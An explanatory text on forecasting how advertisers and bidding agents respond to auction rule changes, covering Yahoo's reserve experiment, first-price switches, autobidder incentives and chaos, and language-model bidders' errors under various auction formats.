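Before the experiment, every keyword had a reserve of 10 cents a click. Yahoo selected 461,648 keywords and calculated the average number of advertisers, average bid and average spread of bids for each. It left out the highest bid in each auction because raising that bid above a certain level changes nothing, so its size doesn't indicate the bidder's value.

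The analysts assumed that values followed a lognormal distribution, in which most values are fairly low and a few are very high. They simulated equilibrium bids for many combinations of mean, spread and number of potential bidders, then chose the combination that best matched the three averages. They had to estimate the number of potential bidders because advertisers with values below 10 cents never appeared in the log. The standard formula for the best reserve, given in the section on equilibrium inversion, then produced a median reserve of 20 cents, with 72 cents or more for a tenth of keywords.

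Reserve prices affect revenue more in search auctions than in auctions for a single item. Suppose two bidders, with values equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, compete for two slots, and the lower slot gets 0.7 clicks for every click on the top one. Without a reserve, each bidder gets at least 0.7 clicks for free and competes only for the other 0.3. Average revenue is therefore 0.3 × 0.33, or 0.1. A reserve of 0.5 raises it to 0.475. With a single slot, the same reserve raises revenue only from 0.33 to 0.42.

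Yahoo moved each keyword's reserve price only 40%, 50% or 60% of the way from 10 cents to the calculated reserve, choosing the percentage at random for most keywords. In a simulation of a keyword with six potential bidders and a best reserve of 37 cents, going halfway captured about two thirds of the possible gain. Setting a reserve too high could cost much more than setting it too low.

### What happened to Yahoo's revenue

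The new reserves applied to 95% of the keywords, and the other 5% kept the old reserve. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared 30 days in May and June 2008 with 30 days in August, after all the new reserves had taken effect. Pages with the new reserves showed almost one fewer ad on average.

Revenue per keyword rose 13% more in the treated group than in the control group, but removing one keyword from the control group cut this estimate to about 8%. The estimate was fragile because of sharp changes in search volume for some keywords, such as a drop in searches related to Mother's Day and a rise in those related to the Beijing Olympics. When the researchers held each keyword's search volume constant, the gain was 2.7% and highly statistically significant.

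| Keywords | Share of revenue | Effect of new reserves on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +2.7% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | 19% | −2.2% |
| At least 10 searches a day | 81% | +3.3% |
| Calculated reserve below 20 cents | 7% | −9.2% |
| Calculated reserve of 20 cents or more | 93% | +3.8% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | 14% | about +10% |
| At least 5.5 advertisers on average | 86% | about +2.5% |

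The theory correctly predicted that revenue would rise overall and that it would rise most where few advertisers competed. But in the simulation of the 37-cent keyword, moving the reserve price halfway to its best level raised revenue by about 12%, three times the actual gain on keywords with high calculated reserves. This comparison is rough because the simulated keyword was only an illustration, but it gives some idea of how much a forecast could have overstated the effect.

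Revenue fell on keywords with low calculated reserves, about half of the sample, although the theory predicted a rise. One likely reason is that the model treated all ads as equally likely to attract clicks, whereas Yahoo gave ads with better quality scores a lower reserve. If a keyword's reserve rose from 10 to 12 cents, an advertiser with a very clickable ad could end up with a reserve below 10 cents. Revenue also fell on rarely searched keywords. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suspect that advertisers paid little attention to their bids on these keywords or that the value estimates were poor.

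The experiment is strong evidence that reserves based on inferred values can raise revenue, but weak evidence that the inferred values were accurate. Revenue changes little when the reserve is near its best level, and Yahoo found no systematic difference between moving reserves 40%, 50% or 60% of the way to the calculated level. Fairly inaccurate values could therefore have led to a similar gain. The comparison also left out the weeks in which Yahoo phased in the new reserves, so it does not show how advertisers adjusted.

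### A forecast checked by a second experiment

*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* tested a forecast more directly, at a major web publisher. The publisher first varied its reserve prices in an experiment, and having reserves raised revenue by 35% compared with having none. The researchers used the results to model how advertisers bid, calculated the best reserves from the model and ran another experiment. Revenue tended to be highest near the calculated reserves.

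The first experiment also suggested that advertisers need a minimum number of *impressions*, or showings of their ad, to reach enough people, which the usual profit formula leaves out. Suppose an advertiser with a value of 4 faces rival bids spread evenly between 0 and 10 in a second-price auction. It would normally bid 4 and win 40% of the time, but if it needs half of the impressions, it bids 5. If the seller then sets a reserve of 5.5, the advertiser raises its bid to 5.5, because otherwise it would get no impressions. An analyst who took the bid of 5 as the advertiser's value would have wrongly expected it to drop out. The researchers estimated the benefit of allowing for such minimums when setting reserves at nine percentage points of revenue.

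This publisher could base its model on how advertisers had responded to different reserves, which a publisher with records from only one set of rules could not do. The final test was also fairly forgiving, because a model can find the reserve with the highest revenue without correctly predicting that revenue or any advertiser's bid.

### The switch to first-price auctions

A new auction format is a harder test because the platform has no past bids made under it. Publishers that sold display advertising in second-price auctions often saw a large gap between the two highest bids, sometimes as much as 70%. Exchanges, the marketplaces that run these auctions, introduced price floors to capture some of the difference, but advertisers suspected them of setting the floors after seeing the bids. A first-price auction removes this suspicion because winners pay what they bid. Large exchanges have adopted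 first-price auctions, although others still offer second-price auctions, according to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023).

Replay and equilibrium theory give very different forecasts for this switch. In the textbook case of two bidders with values between 0 and 1, a second-price auction earns 1/3 on average. Replaying its bids under first-price rules gives 2/3, the average of the higher value. In equilibrium, both bidders halve their bids and revenue stays at 1/3. This is an example of the *revenue equivalence theorem*, under which both formats earn the same on average if certain conditions hold.

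*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) studied four switches away from second-price auctions on an exchange run by Xandr. Publishers switched at different times, so the researchers could compare each group that switched with publishers that still used second-price auctions. They had daily revenue and impressions sold for each publisher and bidder, but not the bids themselves.

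The largest switch, in September 2017, involved 160 websites of a global company. Their average ad price rose from $0.61 per thousand impressions in the month before to $0.85 in the month after. Over the same period, the average ad price at the company's other 38 websites, which switched later, fell from $1.19 to $1.10.

The researchers estimated the effect in two ways. In the simple comparison, they adjusted for seasonal patterns and compared the change in the treated publishers' prices with the change in the controls' prices. In the weighted comparison, they gave more weight to controls whose earlier prices had moved in parallel with the treated publishers' prices. The table shows the results from the July 2026 version of the paper. The jump is measured a day after the switch in the simple comparison and a week after in the weighted one.

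| Switch | Publishers | Jump, simple | Jump, weighted | Increase faded, simple | Increase faded, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | 73% | 43% | Not within 60 days | Not within 10 weeks |
| September 2019 | 44 | 34% | 25% | About 60 days | About 10 weeks |
| April 2020 | 15 | 41% | 25% | About 30 days | About 15 weeks |
| June 2020 | 1 | 63% | None detected | About 30 days | – |

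Neither forecast was right at first. Prices rose, which the equilibrium forecast ruled out in the textbook case, but by less than the replay would suggest. In the two-bidder example, a 43% rise in revenue means bidders are offering about 72% of their value instead of the optimal half. Goke and colleagues conclude that many bidders initially shaded too little. Publishers had told the bidding companies about the rule in advance, and every request for a bid stated the auction type.

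### Did bidders adjust faster to later switches?

It is unclear whether bidders learned from earlier switches. In the simple comparison, prices took less time to come down in 2020 than in 2017 or 2019, which suggests that they did. But the weighted comparison gives a longer adjustment for April 2020 than for September 2019, and the June 2020 estimates are very noisy because that switch involved only one publisher. Noisy data can also make an effect lose statistical significance even if the effect remains. In the simple comparison, the April 2020 increase became significant again after two months before fading once more.

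There is better evidence that some bidding software adjusted faster than other software. Xandr offered advertisers its own bidding algorithm, which the researchers expected to be well prepared because Xandr had coordinated the switches. After the 2017 switch, the average price the algorithm's users paid rose by 39%, and the increase was no longer significant after six days. The average price other bidders paid rose by 84% and stayed high for at least 60 days. Bidder size was a poor predictor of the response, as medium-sized bidders had the smallest price increase and small ones the largest.

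The April 2020 switch was an exception. Xandr's users paid 68% more per impression after it, while other bidders paid 41% more, but Xandr's users bought 80% fewer impressions from those publishers. Goke and colleagues think the algorithm may have shaded its bids so much that it won only the most valuable impressions. If so, the average price rose because the algorithm shaded more, not less.

A higher price per impression does not necessarily mean more revenue either. After the September 2019 switch, the treated publishers sold 43% fewer impressions than in the month before, and their daily revenue fell by 31%, while revenue at the control publishers rose. The revenue equivalence theorem concerns revenue per available impression, sold or unsold, so these data are not a full test of it.

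Because bidders adjust slowly, a platform needs to forecast when bids will change as well as where they will end up. Suppose a switch raises prices by 40% and the increase fades evenly over ten weeks. The average gain is 32% over the first four weeks but about 4% over the first year. A platform could also wrongly reject an accurate equilibrium forecast after a month because prices were still high.

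The update rules from the Bing study are one way to forecast such a path, but their step sizes came from routine bid changes in a market where bids adjusted over hours. Software designed to bid an advertiser's full value may first need new code to bid below that value, which could take its developers weeks. Past bids under second-price rules contain no information about this delay.

### Prices came down, but many bids stayed too high

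Falling prices alone may not show that bidders had learned to shade. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, could test this with individual bids from another platform, which switched to first-price auctions in early 2019. On a large US website, prices and revenue rose after the switch and returned to their expected levels in about five weeks. The researchers then examined 11 ads that ran from a month before the switch until three months after it, using 19 million bids from four major bidders.

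The old second-price rules gave them an unusually good estimate of what each ad's impressions were worth, because the best strategy had been to bid the full value. They compared this with the lowest value that could justify the new bids. If a bidder prefers its bid b to a bid that is lower by s, its value must be at least

b + s · G(b − s) / [G(b) − G(b − s)],

where G is the chance of winning with a given bid. For example, suppose a bid of 10 wins 20% of the time and a bid of 8 would win 15% of the time. Bidding 10 makes sense only if the value is at least 10 + 2 × 0.15/0.05 = 16. If the bidder offered 11 under second-price rules, its value is probably closer to 11. It then earns 0.2 per auction by bidding 10 and would earn 0.45 by bidding 8.

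The researchers estimated G for each bid from the highest rival bids in auctions held within about two hours of it, where the same bidder made a similar bid for the same ad. They did not have to assume the market was in equilibrium, which would have been a poor assumption just after a switch.

Bids fell by only about 5% on average. For the average ad, the new bids implied a value at least 30% higher than the old bids did. Three months after the switch, bids for about three quarters of the ads were still shaded too little, with no sign of improvement. In the first month, the same bidder cut its average bid by 29% for one ad and raised it by 24% for another.

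Alcobendas and Zeithammer found no evidence that a general rise in values explained the high bids. They could not rule out another explanation, that bidders paid too little attention to ads already running. Something else must have brought the website's prices down, such as better bids for new ads or changes by other bidders. The 11 ads ran for longer than most and so are not typical of the market, but they show that an average price can return to its forecast level while many individual bids do not.

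This is a serious problem for value inference. The inequality is essentially the one that Nekipelov and colleagues used for lower alternative bids on Bing, with regret set to zero. A platform that applied it to bids made after the switch would have overestimated the average ad's value by at least 30%. Its forecast of bids under a return to second-price auctions would then have been well above the bids it had received under those rules a few months earlier.

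### Soft floors: a simulated rule change

 

When a new rule has no known equilibrium solution, a platform can simulate how learning agents would respond. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, did this for *soft floors*, a pricing rule common in online advertising markets. Suppose the soft floor is 5. If the two highest bids are 8 and 6, the winner pays 6, as in a second-price auction. If they are 8 and 3, the winner pays the floor of 5. If they are 4 and 3, the winner pays its own bid of 4, whereas an ordinary reserve of 5 would leave the item unsold.

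In the simulated setting described earlier, three bidders faced two kinds of search query and could not adjust their bids to the query. Whether first price or second price did better depended on how the bidders learned. A soft floor of 0.65 ranked second under both learning algorithms, with revenue per ad shown of 0.074 under exponential weights and 0.081 under EXP3-IX. Its lower result was still better than the lower results of first price (0.069) and second price (0.051). A platform that did not know how its advertisers learned might therefore prefer the soft floor as the safest choice.

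Another simulation gave a less favourable forecast. Two regular bidders had values between 0.2 and 1, and two strong bidders with a value of 2 each took part half the time. Revenue was 0.965 without any floor and 0.985 with the best soft floor. An ordinary reserve of 0.6 raised it to 0.998, and a reserve of 1.8 raised it to 1.366. But at a reserve of 2, the strong bidders had nothing to gain from winning, and revenue fell to 0.046. A small overestimate of the strong bidders' value would be enough to cause this drop, which is an extreme case of the risk that led Yahoo to set its reserves below the levels it had calculated.

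These revenue forecasts used values that the researchers had made up. They separately inferred values from real bids on an e-commerce website, but they did not use those values to forecast the effect of a soft floor, and they did not test a soft floor in a live market. The simulations show only what would happen if advertisers learned in the assumed way.

*Targeting Information in Ad Auction Mechanisms* (2026) estimates advertisers' values from auctions on a large retail media platform, which sells advertising to brands, and then simulates replacing the generalized second-price auction with a new format. The simulation forecasts 68% more revenue for the platform and a 29% gain for advertisers. It does not account for the weeks or months that real bidders may need to adapt.

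## Autobidders: when the agent's goal is not its owner's value

An autobidder bids for an advertiser according to a budget, a target or a stated value that the advertiser enters. Methods that infer values from bids can at best recover the number the agent uses. If the owner entered 10 for a click worth 6, a perfect analysis of the bids gives 10. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that whether owners have a reason to mislead their own agents depends on the auction format.

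### Why an owner might exaggerate

In the model, two owners each report a value to their own agent, and the agents bid against each other in a long series of auctions for the same kind of item. The agents use multiplicative weights, the family of algorithms that includes exponential weights, and never bid above the value their owner reported.

In a second-price auction, both agents should bid their full values, in which case the winner pays the lower value. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that the agent with the higher value wins in the long run but pays less than the lower value. Both agents start out bidding almost at random, but the one with the higher value soon learns to bid above its rival's maximum. The rival then loses whatever it bids, so it never learns that some bids are better than others and keeps spreading its bids between zero and its value. The winner pays these losing bids, which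 averaged about 0.27 in a simulation with values of 1 and 0.5.

Suppose an owner's true value is 0.4 and the rival's agent has a value of 0.5. If the owner reports 0.4, its agent always loses. If the owner reports 1, its agent almost always wins, paying about 0.27 for a profit of 0.13 a round. Exaggerating more lowers the price further, towards 0.25, because the rival's agent wins fewer early rounds and so has less chance to learn to bid high.

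A first-price auction removes this incentive. If the agents' bidding stabilizes, the agent with the higher reported value wins and pays roughly the lower reported value. The owner with a value of 0.4 would have to pay about 0.5 to win, so it does best by reporting its true value. The proof covers all *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely choose bids that have done clearly worse than others so far.

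### A new format brings new instructions

Suppose a platform runs the second-price auction with reports of 1 and 0.5, and recovers both numbers exactly from the bids. It forecasts that after a switch to first price, the agent that reported 1 will still win and will pay about 0.5, up from 0.27. At that price the agent's owner would lose 0.1 a round, so the owner lowers the report to 0.4. The rival now wins and pays about 0.4, which means the platform predicted the wrong winner and a price 25% too high.

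The opposite switch, from first price to second price, is even harder to forecast. Under first-price rules both owners report their true values, so the platform can learn that these are 0.4 and 0.5. After the switch, either owner might be the one to exaggerate. The other owner then loses and has no reason to prefer one losing report to another, but the price is about half of what it reports. Kolumbus and Nisan conclude that they cannot reasonably predict revenue.

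First-price rules do not guarantee that owners report their values truthfully when there are several slots. Kolumbus and Nisan studied two advertisers who both value a click at 1 and compete for two slots, one with twice as many clicks as the other. In equilibrium, one advertiser reports the highest value it can and the other reports about 0.54. The platform then gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% if both report truthfully. If both report high values, both lose money. These figures come from a formula that matches simulations but that the researchers could not derive from theory.

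Sellers have similar incentives. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose agents choose how much to produce, where the market price is 1 minus total output. Each firm's true cost is 0.5 a unit, but in equilibrium each tells its agent 0.4. The agent then produces more, which makes the other firm's agent cut back. If the platform introduced a fee of 0.1 a unit, the reported costs would rise by 0.12 by the same formulas, so the amount by which firms understate their costs also depends on the rules.

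Exaggeration is profitable in the second-price auction because the losing agent stops learning. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that the losing agent learns to bid its true value if it learns strictly faster than the winner. Earlier work reviewed in the paper found the same when values change every round, because each agent then wins sometimes. A platform can also help the loser learn by occasionally letting the lower bid win, under payment rules that make bidding the true value strictly better than any other bid. With enough rounds, this can earn the platform more than a second-price auction with the best reserve.

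An owner's incentive to misreport its value also depends on the kind of agent it has. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) shows that the most an owner can gain by misreporting is the difference between what it earns from the agent's action when it reports truthfully and what it would earn from the best action any report could prompt. If the agent bids the value it was told, the owner does best to report honestly in a second-price auction and to under-report in a first-price auction, which is the reverse of the result for learning agents.

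Safeguards can also lead owners to misreport their values. In one of Dube's examples, a rule caps an agent's bids at 40% of the value its owner reports, but the best bid is half the true value. An owner with a value of 10 therefore reports 12.5 so that its agent can still bid 5. An analyst with access to the reports would see them rise by 25% after the cap, although the true value had not changed. When Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers, inflating the report left the owner better off with every model.

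### Agents with a budget or a target

Many autobidders do not ask for a value at all. The owner sets a limit on spending, and the software tries to win as much as it can within that limit. Let vⱼ be the value of winning auction j, for example the number of sales it is expected to bring. Let xⱼ be 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it loses, and let pⱼ be what it pays. The agent maximizes

Σ vⱼ · xⱼ

subject to one or both of these constraints:

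- Budget: Σ pⱼ ≤ B
- Return on spend: Σ vⱼ · xⱼ ≥ τ · Σ pⱼ

If vⱼ counts sales, a return target of τ is the same as a target cost of T = 1/τ per sale.

Payments appear only in the constraints, so money the agent saves is worth nothing to it unless it can buy something else. A profit-maximizing agent refuses any sale that costs more than it is worth. An agent with a return target buys expensive sales too, as long as cheap ones keep the average within the target. In second-price auctions, it can do this by bidding the same multiple of vⱼ everywhere and choosing the highest multiple that meets the constraint. (Some models of budgets, including the one in Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Bid with Unknown Private Values in Budget-Constrained First-Price Auctions*, instead maximize profit within the budget.)

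A model in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) shows what happens when an analyst fits the profit formula to such an agent. Suppose each auction offers one sale at a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent has a target average cost per sale of T = 0.4. With a reserve price of r, its best bid is T + √(T² − r²). Without a reserve, it bids 0.8, wins 80% of auctions and pays 0.4 on average. A profit-maximizer bids its value in a second-price auction, so the analyst concludes that a sale is worth 0.8.

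The platform now considers a reserve of 0.32.

| | Bid | Share won | Average price | Revenue per auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0.80 | 80% | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| Reserve of 0.32, profit forecast | 0.80 | 80% | 0.464 | 0.371 |
| Reserve of 0.32, agent with target of 0.4 | 0.64 | 64% | 0.400 | 0.256 |

The analyst forecasts that revenue will rise by 16%, but it falls by 20%. The reserve raises the price of the cheap sales, so the agent can afford fewer expensive ones. If the analyst fits the profit formula again, the inferred value is 0.64. The advertiser's value appears to have fallen by a fifth, although its goal has not changed.

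For an agent with a budget, the inferred value can move the other way. With a budget of 0.18 per auction and no reserve, the agent bids 0.6, which wins 60% of auctions at an average price of 0.3 and so spends the budget exactly. If every price doubles, it raises its bid to 0.85 to keep spending the full budget, and the analyst concludes that a sale has become 41% more valuable.

### The owner may change the target

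Reading the target instead of inferring a value does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the owner maximizes profit and values a sale at 0.8. Without a reserve, it can enter a target of 0.4 to get the bid it wants, which is 0.8. With the reserve, it has to raise the target to 0.464 to keep that bid. If it does, revenue is 0.371, as the profit formula predicted. An owner that maximizes profit and one that does not have the same old target and old bids, so the platform cannot tell from them whether revenue will rise or fall.

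Mehta and Perlroth explain why an owner who cares about profit might still choose a target. If the owner stated its value of 0.8, a platform that could change the rules afterwards would raise the reserve to 0.8 and take all the profit. With a target of 0.4, a higher reserve only makes the agent buy less, which reduces the platform's revenue.

Field experiments suggest that advertisers differ in their goals. In a second-price auction, a bidder that maximizes profit should not change its bid in response to a reserve unless the reserve exceeds its value. But when Google randomly varied reserves on its advertising exchange, a significant group of buyers lowered their bids as reserves rose. *Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers* (Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2018) shows that a minimum return on investment can explain this. In the publisher experiment from the previous section, where advertisers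 seemed to need a minimum number of impressions, bids rose instead (Choi and Mela, *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, 2018). A platform could use small random changes in reserves to find out which goal an agent has before attempting a larger change.

Owners can also gain by misstating their constraints. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) gives an example with four searches sold in second-price auctions.

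| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Advertiser 1 has a budget of 20 and advertiser 2 has 49. In one equilibrium, advertiser 1's agent bids 70% of its values and wins searches 1 and 2. Those low bids let advertiser 2's agent buy searches 3 and 4 for 35. If advertiser 1 reports a budget of only 10, that equilibrium disappears. Its agent now bids its full values, which would raise the cost of searches 3 and 4 to 50, more than advertiser 2 can spend. Advertiser 1 wins three searches for 10 instead of two for about 19.

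With the true budget of 20, there is also an equilibrium in which advertiser 1 wins all three, so whether lying helps the owner depends on which equilibrium it expects. For target costs, Liaw and Zhu (2025) prove in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that an owner cannot gain by understating its target in a second-price auction if it judges each report by its worst outcome, or each by its best. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that owners also cannot gain by misreporting in first-price auctions if their agents must bid the same multiple of value in every auction, although an owner might then gain by splitting its campaign in two.

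### Chaos with known goals and known algorithms

Suppose the platform knows every goal, value and update rule, and no owner ever changes its instructions. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, show that a long-run forecast may still be impossible. In their model, autobidders compete for many items in second-price auctions. Agent i bids mᵢ times its value for each item and adjusts this multiplier according to

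dmᵢ/dt = value won − payments.

The values are scaled so that the return target is 1. The agent raises its bids when it spends less than its target allows and lowers them when it spends more.

One of their examples has a single agent and many small items with reserve prices spread evenly from zero upwards. Each item is worth 1 per unit. With a multiplier of m, the agent buys everything priced below m, gaining a value of m for a payment of m²/2. The two are equal at m = 2. If the agent adjusts in steps, its next multiplier is

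m + η(m − m²/2).

With a step size η below 2, the multiplier settles at 2. With a step size of 3, it goes from 1 to 2.5, then 0.625, then 1.91, and never settles. Starting at 1.001 instead of 1 changes the multiplier after ten steps from 0.77 to 0.08. The platform would need to know the starting multiplier extremely precisely to forecast even a few dozen steps.

This example needs a large step size, which a careful designer could avoid, but the result for continuous adjustment is harder to dismiss. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that a market of autobidders can imitate a wide class of systems as closely as desired, including Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit famous for chaotic behaviour. The main obstacle was that when one agent bids more, its competitors pay more and cut back. To create the opposite effect, the researchers added an agent whose multiplier stays close to 3 − m, where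 m is the first agent's multiplier. When m rises, the added agent bids less, so an agent competing with it can afford to bid more.

They checked numerically that the resulting market is chaotic. At the rate they measured, a small error grows tenfold about every 16 units of the model's time, so each additional correct digit in the starting data extends the forecast by only about 16 units. They chose the market's items and reserve prices carefully to make a mathematical point, and did not look for chaos in real bids. Their result rules out a general guarantee that autobidders settle down, but does not show how often autobidders fail to do so.

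### What remains predictable

We can forecast some averages even when the bids are unpredictable. In the continuous model, the multiplier changes at a rate equal to the difference between value won and payments. The average difference over a period of length T is therefore the total change in the multiplier divided by T. If the multiplier stays between 0 and M, this average is at most M/T in size. With M = 2 and T = 1,000, average payments are within 0.002 of average value won, however erratic the bids are.

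Anagnostides and colleagues review earlier work on closely related update rules. That work shows that under these rules, the advertisers together get at least half of the greatest possible total value, measured by what they are willing to pay, even if their bids never settle.

Neither result determines the level of revenue. In the example with one agent, average revenue is 2 if the multiplier settles, but about 1.33 with a step size of 3. Both starting points give this lower average in the long run, so a platform could find it by simulation if it knew the step size. In another example, two agents prefer different items, and each item is worth 2 to the agent that prefers it and 1 to the other agent. Average revenue is 4 whether or not the bids are chaotic. The chaos disappears if the agents never bid below their values.

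### When the platform runs the autobidder

A platform that supplies the bidding software can read every budget and target instead of inferring them. It also knows the update rule, which Noti and Syrgkanis had to estimate from bids. Li and Tang (2022) point out in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that such a platform often predicts the values of ads as well.

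Forecasting is still hard when agents with return targets compete in second-price auctions, because no known efficient method finds even an approximate equilibrium in every case. There may be several equilibria, and even approximating the highest revenue among them is hard. Live tests can also mislead. An agent sets its bids based on its results across all auctions, so a higher reserve price in the test auctions can change its bids in the control auctions. Li and Tang find that first-price auctions mostly avoid these problems.

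The platform also cannot see why an owner chose the agent's settings. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (2023) notes that simple limits such as a budget or maximum bid may be unable to express what a profit-seeking advertiser wants. Large advertisers may also use bidding software from another company, so an exchange may not see the settings at all.

Even the platform's prediction of value can differ from what an ad is worth. Hu and colleagues distinguish the predicted value of a sale from the value the ad adds, since some customers would have bought anyway. Suppose 10% of people who see an ad buy a product that earns the advertiser 50 dollars, but 6% would have bought it without the ad. The software may value each showing at 5 dollars, although it adds only 2. If a new rule raises the price of a showing from 1.50 to 3 dollars, the software still calculates a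 good return, but an owner who has measured the ad's added value will tell it to stop.

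## Language-model bidders under different auction rules

The autobidders in the previous section follow a formula, though the platform may not know the numbers in it. An agent built on a language model instead reads its owner's instructions and a description of the auction, usually writes out some reasoning, and then bids. Researchers can assign these agents any valuation and change the auction rules to see how the same bidder acts under each rule.

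### GPT-4o bids much the same whatever the winner pays

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes ran second-price auctions among three language-model bidders. Each bidder received a whole-dollar value from $0 to $49, all equally likely, then wrote a short plan and submitted a bid.

The researchers also ran the auction as an *ascending clock*, an open format in which bidders drop out as the price rises, here in 50-cent steps. The last remaining bidder pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out, so standard theory predicts the same outcome as with sealed bids. The table shows the average difference between bid and value, in dollars.

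| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too little on average in the sealed-bid auction and came closer to their values in the clock auction. Claude's average error was small partly because its high and low bids cancelled out. Its typical error in either direction was about 2 dollars.

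GPT-4o also bid in first-price auctions and in third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. In equilibrium, the three bidders would bid two thirds of their value under first-price rules, all of it under second-price rules and more than all of it under third-price rules. Averaged over several wordings of the rules, GPT-4o bid 82% of its value under first-price rules and 88% under each of the other two. Under each rule, GPT-4o wrote in 60% to 68% of its plans that it intended to bid below value.

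### An equilibrium forecast that is 40% too high

Suppose a platform has only the first-price bids and wants to forecast bids after a switch to second-price rules. Equilibrium inversion here estimates an agent's value by multiplying its bid by 3/2, so a bid of 0.82 times the true value gives an estimate of 1.23 times the true value. The platform expects the agent to bid that estimate after the switch, but GPT-4o bids 0.88 times its value, so the forecast is 40% too high.

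The table shows the resulting revenue if every bid is exactly the average share of value.

| | Revenue per auction |
|---|---|
| First price, actual | $30.1 |
| Second price, forecast from equilibrium | $30.1 |
| Second price, forecast by replaying the old bids | $20.1 |
| Second price, actual | $21.6 |

The equilibrium forecast misses a fall in revenue of more than a quarter. Replaying the old bids under the new rule gives a forecast only 7% too low, because GPT-4o hardly adapts to the change. For a switch from second-price to first-price, an analyst would take the second-price bids as true values and forecast first-price bids of about 59% of value, which is 28% below what GPT-4o bids.

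Assuming low regret instead of equilibrium helps only partly. A GPT-4o agent with a value of 20 bids 16.4 in the first-price auction, which earns about 18% less than the best bid against the same rivals. An analyst who allows a shortfall of up to 19% infers a value between about 20 and 34. This range includes the true value, but after the switch the agent bids only 17.6, which is below the whole range. To predict that bid, the analyst would also have to allow for mistakes under the new rules.

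The agent may also fail to learn from its mistakes. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; last revised September 2026), GPT-4o bid for 15 rounds and could see the results of earlier auctions. Its average error in first-price auctions was the same in the last five rounds as in the first five, and it did not improve in second-price auctions either. Fifteen rounds is a short time for a bidding agent, but using low-regret methods requires some evidence that the agent corrects bids that do badly.

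### The same ordering of formats as people

Shah and colleagues compared five language models with people in seven kinds of auction. They measured the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. They had to reconstruct the human figures from summary statistics in published experiments. The table covers auctions in which each bidder has a private, independent value.

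| Bidder | First price | Second price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. They also did better in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones wherever there was enough data to compare. Ranking five auction formats by the size of bidders' errors put eight of the ten pairs in the same order for GPT-4o as for people.

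A platform can use this ordering to predict which format will produce bids further from theory, but not whether revenue will be above or below the theoretical level. People who misbid in second-price auctions mostly bid too much, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's errors were underbids. Shah and colleagues were testing whether language models can stand in for human bidders, and they advise against using them to predict revenue from people. But for a platform whose bidders are language models, the size and direction of the models' errors are useful data.

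Although GPT-4o mostly ignored the payment rule, it responded strongly to a change in the closing rule. In simulated eBay-style auctions, three bidders could raise their maximum bids over ten periods. With a fixed closing time, the winner made its final bid in the last scheduled period in 63% of auctions. When the rules extended the auction after a late change of leader, this fell to 7%. Real bidders also bid late more often on eBay, which had a fixed close, than in Amazon's early auctions, which could be extended. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) likewise found that changing only the rules of a simulated market changed prices, quantities and how language-model traders divided the gains. An analyst therefore can't assume that such agents will ignore all rule changes because they mostly ignored one.

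### Newer models and a misleading description

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash date from 2024 and early 2025. *Engineering Simplicity* deliberately used models that still made mistakes. Its appendix covers GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given the usual description of a second-price auction, these models made bids that differed from their values by an average of only 3 cents. GPT-5 mini also bid almost exactly the equilibrium amount in Shah and colleagues' first-price auctions. If it bids 20 against two rivals in such an auction, equilibrium inversion correctly gives a value of 30, which is also what it will bid under second-price rules.

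But a different description of the same second-price rule caused some of these models to make large errors. The new text told bidders that their "price to win" was the highest bid by any other player, and that they would pay this price if they bid more. Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding its exact value to missing it by an average of $8.70. Many of its plans correctly derived the equilibrium for a first-price auction instead of a second-price one. If all three bidders shade their bids by a third for this reason, revenue falls by a third, even though the platform changed only the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid correctly.

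Even GPT-5-mini had trouble outside the simplest auctions. When the item was worth the same to everyone but each bidder had only an estimate, its errors averaged 30% in first-price auctions and 15% in second-price ones. It never completed a clock auction because it stated the best strategy for the whole auction instead of deciding at each price whether to stay in. The researchers therefore recorded no bids, and a platform that had predicted the model's strategy correctly would still have received none.

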